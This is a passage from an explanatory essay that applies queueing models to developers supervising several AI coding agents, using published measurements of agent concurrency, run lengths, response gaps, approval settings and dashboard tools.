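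This rule treats the harm from an escaped error as fixed while the reviewer's time becomes more valuable. That is reasonable if customers bear most of the harm. But if the only harm is the time the same reviewer spends on repairs, a busier queue makes checking time and repair time more valuable in the same proportion. The lowest risk worth checking is then 1/(κR), whatever the length of the queue. With κ at 2 and 5-hour repairs, a reviewer should check every draft with a risk above 10 per cent. Lighter review under pressure is therefore hardest to justify for a developer who has to fix every mistake personally.

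Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random in security review, because an attacker who knows the rule can aim for a risk just below the threshold. They also assume that longer checking makes escaped errors rarer but no less serious. If reviewers instead tend to find the worst errors first, careful checking also shortens the repairs, and AI is less likely to lengthen the queue.

### Do people follow the rule?

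*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (2013) had reached a similar conclusion for diagnostic services, where each extra test delays the customers who are waiting. Under certain conditions, the server should require less certainty before it stops testing as the line gets longer. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* found in the laboratory that people adjusted too little to the length of the line. They stopped testing too early when few customers were waiting and too late when many were, so they were both less accurate and slower than they could have been.

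The evidence that hurried work comes back is clearer in hospitals. According to *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, a full unit tends to discharge patients early, and these patients are more likely to need readmission. Discharging a patient early frees a bed at once, but a readmission may use far more capacity than the early discharge saved.

The evidence from code review is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

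This would fit longer queues leading to lighter checking, but Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long a review took to arrive and whether it was an approval. Their preferred explanation is habituation, in which people with a growing workload stop looking closely after many uneventful approvals. They also had no measure of the code's quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. Lighter review does not always bring more work back, either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no rise in reverts or later fixes at a company where the load per reviewer had doubled.

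### When hurrying lengthens the queue

*The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero* (Begeman, 2026) describes a vicious circle in which rushed reviewers approve faulty changes, the faults return as bug fixes, and the longer queue makes reviewers rush even more. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the number of returning faults rises as reviewers spend less time on each change.

If the operator spends S on average each time they handle an item, including repeats, and a share p of items return after each handling, each item takes an average of S/(1 − p) of the operator's time in total. If S is halved and the share returning rises from 10 to 40 per cent, that total still falls, but it increases if the share rises above 55 per cent.

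Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, study a system in which staff work faster once the number of customers reaches a threshold. Some customers come back after a delay, and more do so if their service was hurried. In one simulation, working twice as fast raised the return rate from 50 to 60 per cent but still reduced the total work per customer by more than a third.

If hurrying adds more returning work than it saves, the system can have two stable states. In one simulated run, the number of customers waiting or in service stayed around 24, below the threshold of 35, for about 220 days. It then rose to around 40, and returning customers kept the staff busy and hurrying nearly all the time. Neither the staff nor the average rate of new arrivals had changed, so a chance burst of arrivals could have been enough to cause the shift.

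An operator can also spend too long on each item. *The Production of Service* (Zychlinski and Gurvich, 2026) models items that leave once they reach a chosen quality, with fewer returns if that quality is higher. In the hardest case the model allows, where no item is certain to stay fixed, total work is lowest when 28 per cent of items return after each handling. Halving the time per handling from that point would raise returns to 73 per cent and increase total work by a third. Doubling it would nearly eliminate returns but increase total work by 44 per cent. The model counts only working time, not the harm from mistakes, so an operator who approves changes to a payment system should spend longer on each item than the time that minimises total work.

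### Repairs in a closed queue

Bartolucci and Vivo's results about waiting are theoretical and apply to open queues. When a developer's agents always have a draft waiting, however, output depends only on the average human time per task. In the earlier example, AI would raise output from 1 task an hour to 1.25, even though the same figures lengthen the wait in an open queue. If 15 per cent of tasks needed the 5-hour repair instead of 10 per cent, the average time would be 1.05 hours and output would fall to 0.95 tasks an hour.

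With fewer agents, uneven handling times still reduce output somewhat. In the earlier example with eight agents, replacing constant 1-minute handling times with a mix of approvals and reviews reduced the operator's utilization from 74 to 66 per cent. A 5-hour repair has a similar effect, since agents with short runs will all be blocked long before it ends.

The two kinds of queue also respond differently to improvements in repairs. The fully busy developer would finish 1.8 tasks an hour whether repairs became half as frequent or half as long. In the open queue, with 0.6 tasks arriving an hour, making repairs half as frequent would cut the average wait from 1.67 hours to 0.67, while making them half as long would cut it to 0.39.

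## What do measurements of people running several agents show?

Runs of 9 minutes and handlings of 1 minute are invented figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Applying the model to real developers requires measuring how many agents each person has, how long the agents run, how long a blocked agent waits, and how long the person then spends on it. Since late 2025, companies and universities have published a good deal about the first two, but much less about the waits and the time people spend on each agent. The usual logs record when an agent stopped and when the person's next message arrived, but not when the person noticed the stop or started reading.

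### How many agents people run

Jellyfish sells software that measures how engineering teams work. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* counts the Claude Code sessions each user had active at once over 30 days. It found that 84 per cent of users never had more than two active at once, 11.4 per cent reached three, and 4.7 per cent reached four or more. Several sessions were active at once in only 6.1 per cent of all active time. Even the users who reached four or more spent over 80 per cent of their active time with a single session.

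The company suspects that people can't pay attention to more than one or two agents. That would fit the queueing model, in which the average number of agents running is XZ. Since X can't exceed 1/S, this average can't exceed Z/S. If a run (Z) takes no longer than a handling (S), at most one agent runs on average, however many the operator has open.

But the overlap could be just as small even if nobody were short of attention. A session seems to count as active only while the agent works or the user types, so a stopped agent isn't counted. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines 35,037 sessions of a coding agent in everyday use over 24 hours and finds that the median session was executing for only 20 per cent of the time it was open. If a developer kept two such sessions open all day and they ran independently, both would run at once 4 per cent of the time, and at least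 one would run 36 per cent of the time. They would therefore overlap for only 11 per cent of the active time, even though the developer had two agents open all day.

Counting users also gives someone who has barely tried the tool the same weight as someone who uses it every day. Among users who never had two sessions active at once, the median was 0.7 active hours in the month, compared with 32.5 hours among those who reached four or more simultaneous sessions. This second group made more commits per hour, but that isn't evidence that extra agents made them more productive, since the two groups are so different.

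Jellyfish Research couldn't see agents from other companies, or sub-agents, which a session starts by itself. Leaving out sub-agents matters less because they report to the agent that started them, so they usually don't add to the operator's queue.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. It counts two agents as concurrent if they worked in different threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. In the week before 11 June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once, and most of the others never had more than two. More than 10 per cent of all users had three or more at some point. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7 per cent kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6 per cent had five or more at some point.

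Everyone who worked on that paper was a paid contractor or an employee of OpenAI, which sells Codex. OpenAI's staff can use Codex without limits, and they share techniques with one another. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the staff unrepresentative of organizations today.

A weekly peak can come from less than a minute's overlap, so it doesn't reliably indicate the average number of agents running. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours, or an average of 0.3 agents over an eight-hour day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Both totals include pauses of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, so an agent that waits 20 minutes for permission can count as running throughout.

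People who deliberately work with several agents seem to settle on about three. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 regular users of parallel coding agents at Microsoft's research organization. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. They typically started another agent while waiting for the first.

### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled.

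Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports agent run times from the spring of 2026, with a median of 1 minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. It records them in whole minutes, with a minimum of 1, so the true median could be well below a minute. The run times include pauses. In a small sample of the longest runs, the company found agents that were mostly waiting for automated tests or checking on something every ten minutes. The queueing model should count such pauses as run time, because the agent doesn't need the operator during them.

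*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily research. It also reports a mean, which the queueing model requires.

| Length of a run | Anthropic | Jellyfish Research | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 45 seconds | 1 minute | 38 seconds |
| Mean | not given | not given | 4.3 minutes |
| 99th percentile | not given | 27 minutes | 44 minutes |
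| 99.9th percentile | over 45 minutes | 94 minutes | not given |

The mean is nearly seven times the median, so the choice between them greatly changes the saturation point, 1 + Z/S. The handling times in the next table are assumptions.

| Handling time | Agents at saturation, 45-second runs | Agents at saturation, 4.3-minute runs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 4.0 | 18.2 |
| 1 minute | 1.8 | 5.3 |
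| 3 minutes | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 minutes | 1.1 | 1.4 |

An operator's free time depends on the total time that agents spend running, and most of that total doesn't come from typical runs. The median run time therefore understates how many agents an operator can handle. It implies that two are too many for an operator who needs a minute per request. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, nine runs in ten ended within 6.4 minutes, but the longest tenth must account for at least about a third of all running time. Zed, which makes a code editor, publishes weekly data on the turn times of agents that run in it, but only as percentiles, which aren't enough to calculate a saturation point.

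Even the mean of 4.3 minutes may not fit any particular person, because it combines developers who send a series of quick corrections with developers who hand over long jobs. Long requests also tend to come earlier in a piece of work than short ones. In a sample of personal Codex accounts, Johnston and colleagues estimated that the first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of an experienced person's time. An operator who starts several tasks together may therefore have a quiet spell at first and then many short runs that end close together.

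### How much of the gap is handling?

Zhu and colleagues also measured the gap between the last event in a session and the user's next message. The median was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes because some people left sessions open overnight or for days. With each gap capped at an hour, their totals imply a mean of about 7 minutes.

Those 7 minutes cover everything that happens before the person replies. The operator may have been reading the agent's work, busy with another agent, away from the desk, or unaware that the agent had stopped. With 4.3-minute runs, the saturation point is 1.6 agents if all 7 minutes are handling and 5.3 agents if only 1 minute is. The same log could therefore come from a developer who is overloaded with two agents or from one who could run five.

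The gaps don't include a developer's review of the final result if the developer then closes the session, because no further message follows. The median session had only one request. Final reviews may well take the longest to handle, in which case the average handling time is longer than an estimate based on the gaps.

Some blocked time, however, is counted in the run times. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question, and Zhu and colleagues count the wait for an answer as tool time. Waits for approval are harder to separate. For most tool calls, Codex records both the total time and the time spent executing. Over 253,391 calls, the difference came to 78 hours, or 19 per cent of the total time. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, but one call in a hundred had a delay of 10 seconds or more. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals cause many of the long delays, though starting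 programs and passing on their output also take time. Even if approvals caused the whole difference, permission prompts didn't hold up these developers' Codex agents for long, perhaps because the developers had approved most actions in advance.

### What a long wait costs

Most of the idle periods in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, which can be long enough to raise costs. A language model needs an agent's earlier history at every step, so the service keeps a processed copy in a cache to avoid repeating the work. In the system studied, the copy expired after five minutes without use, and the service had to process the history again at the next step. This happened at least once in 59.4 per cent of sessions. At list prices, the repeated processing made up an estimated 31.5 per cent of the total cost.

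In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median step used about 119,000 tokens of cached history (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At the Claude Opus prices that both papers use, reading that history from the cache costs about 6 cents, and processing it again costs about 74 cents. The difference of about 68 cents is less than a minute's pay for a developer who earns a dollar a minute, so avoiding it doesn't justify interrupting a difficult review, though it can add up over dozens of stops a day.

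Waiting also costs almost nothing for the first five minutes and then 68 cents all at once, whereas Smith's rule assumes that every minute costs the same. If two agents' requests are equally quick to answer, the operator should take the agent that stopped four minutes ago before the one that stopped six minutes ago, because the 68 cents for the second is already lost.

### Approvals, questions and interruptions

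Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without manual approval. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions did so in about 20 per cent of their sessions, and the share rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Claude Code requires approvals by default, so part of the rise may come from people discovering that they can change the setting. Part may also come from people who never came to trust the agent and gave up long before their 750th session.

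The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The queueing model leaves out this kind of work because it assumes that the operator acts only when an agent is blocked. An interruption takes the operator's time and cuts a run short without a request from the agent. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

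Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for the agent's own stops:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

These stops probably take very different amounts of time to handle. Someone can provide a missing password in seconds, or even before the agent starts, but choosing between two designs may mean reading about both. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A developer who moves to more ambitious tasks may therefore get both longer runs and harder questions.

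Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An operator can handle at most 1/(kS) tasks per unit of time, where k is the number of interventions per task and S is the average time each one takes. If a session is one task and S stayed the same, this ceiling would have risen by 64 per cent. It would have risen less if mainly easy interventions disappeared, because the remaining ones would take longer on average. Anthropic didn't report how long the interventions took.

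### Requests that people miss

In the drone experiment described earlier, the operators' failure to notice problems caused about two thirds of the delay. Coding agents can send notifications, but their users still report missing events. Before trying ParallelPilot, 11 of 16 developers said they missed changes in their agents' status. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 users, who most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer only when they happened to return to its session.

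Ten of the 14 people had arranged their windows to show every session at a glance. They could see most changes, but the windows were too small to show detail. The other four switched between full screens and could miss what happened on the ones they weren't looking at.

Watching one agent closely isn't a sure remedy either. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. One missed the end of runs "all the time", even when watching for it. Ten often watched their agents to catch mistakes, but they mostly found the record of the agent's reasoning hard to follow.

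Interviews can show that people miss requests, but not how much time the agents lose. In the earlier example with ten agents, output fell by 11 per cent when the operator took an average of 2 minutes to notice each stop. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter, and a developer who remembers only the worst cases can't tell which delay is more typical.

### Does a better overview help?

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to make such stops easier to notice. It has a planner that identifies tasks agents can do in parallel, a log of each agent's work, and a dashboard that marks agents in need of input. Sixteen developers at the same company tried it, most of whom had little experience with parallel agents. Each worked on two small projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without, in an order that varied from person to person. They had 20 minutes and six tickets (written task descriptions)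 per project, and could run several agents in both cases.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, average | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute, average | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents at once, average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 | 14 |

The number of tickets per minute rose by 63 per cent. By Little's law, this rate equals the number of agents at work divided by the time an agent needs per ticket, including waiting. If the average number of agents rose by 41 per cent, as the peak did, the extra agents account for most of the gain. The rest would require each ticket to take about a seventh less time. The participants also said they spent less effort tracking agents and switched contexts less.

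Developers who already manage well would probably gain less. Those who completed all six tickets both times took 12.4 minutes with ParallelPilot and 15.9 without it, so they completed 28 per cent more tickets per minute with it. This group had at most eight people.

It is also unclear which part of the tool helped. Fewer participants saw their agents overlap or conflict, but the planner would explain this as well as the dashboard would. Measuring the value of faster noticing would require testing the dashboard alone.

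The developers didn't have to review code, manage pull requests or merge changes in either condition. They mainly gave instructions, answered questions and checked that tickets were done. An operator who spends ten minutes reading each change would gain much less from seeing sooner that a change is ready, because a busy operator couldn't start on it anyway.

Participants didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents with ParallelPilot. With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. But a dashboard mainly shows people which agent needs attention, and they still have to understand that agent's work before they can correct it.

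### Using short runs for something else

While an agent runs, the operator can also think about its task instead of starting another agent. Pu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested a tool for this called Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. It points out decisions the agent made without being told to, suggests ideas to explore and helps the user draft the next instruction.

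Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. Across 119 waits, the median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 with it. People left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 with it. They spent 35 per cent of the waiting time in other tabs without it and 13 per cent with it. With Sidecar, they felt less distracted and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but reported a higher mental workload.

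In the queueing model, using Sidecar could help if better instructions reduce the number of handlings per task. The operator could instead run a second agent. For a rough comparison, suppose runs average 75 seconds and handlings 1 minute, both exponentially distributed. One agent then sends about 27 requests an hour and two send about 45. To finish as many tasks with one agent as with two, the operator would have to cut the number of handlings per task by 40 per cent, which is a lot to expect from a side chat.

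The comparison assumes that the operator loses nothing by switching to the second agent, but the interviews suggest otherwise. People told Pu and colleagues that another task often absorbed them for longer than they intended. They also had trouble deciding whether to switch, since a run could take "five seconds, or like an hour". Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict how long each run would last, but gave up because the predictions were inaccurate and usually too long. Without such predictions, an operator also can't follow the scheduling rules that rank agents by the length of their next run.
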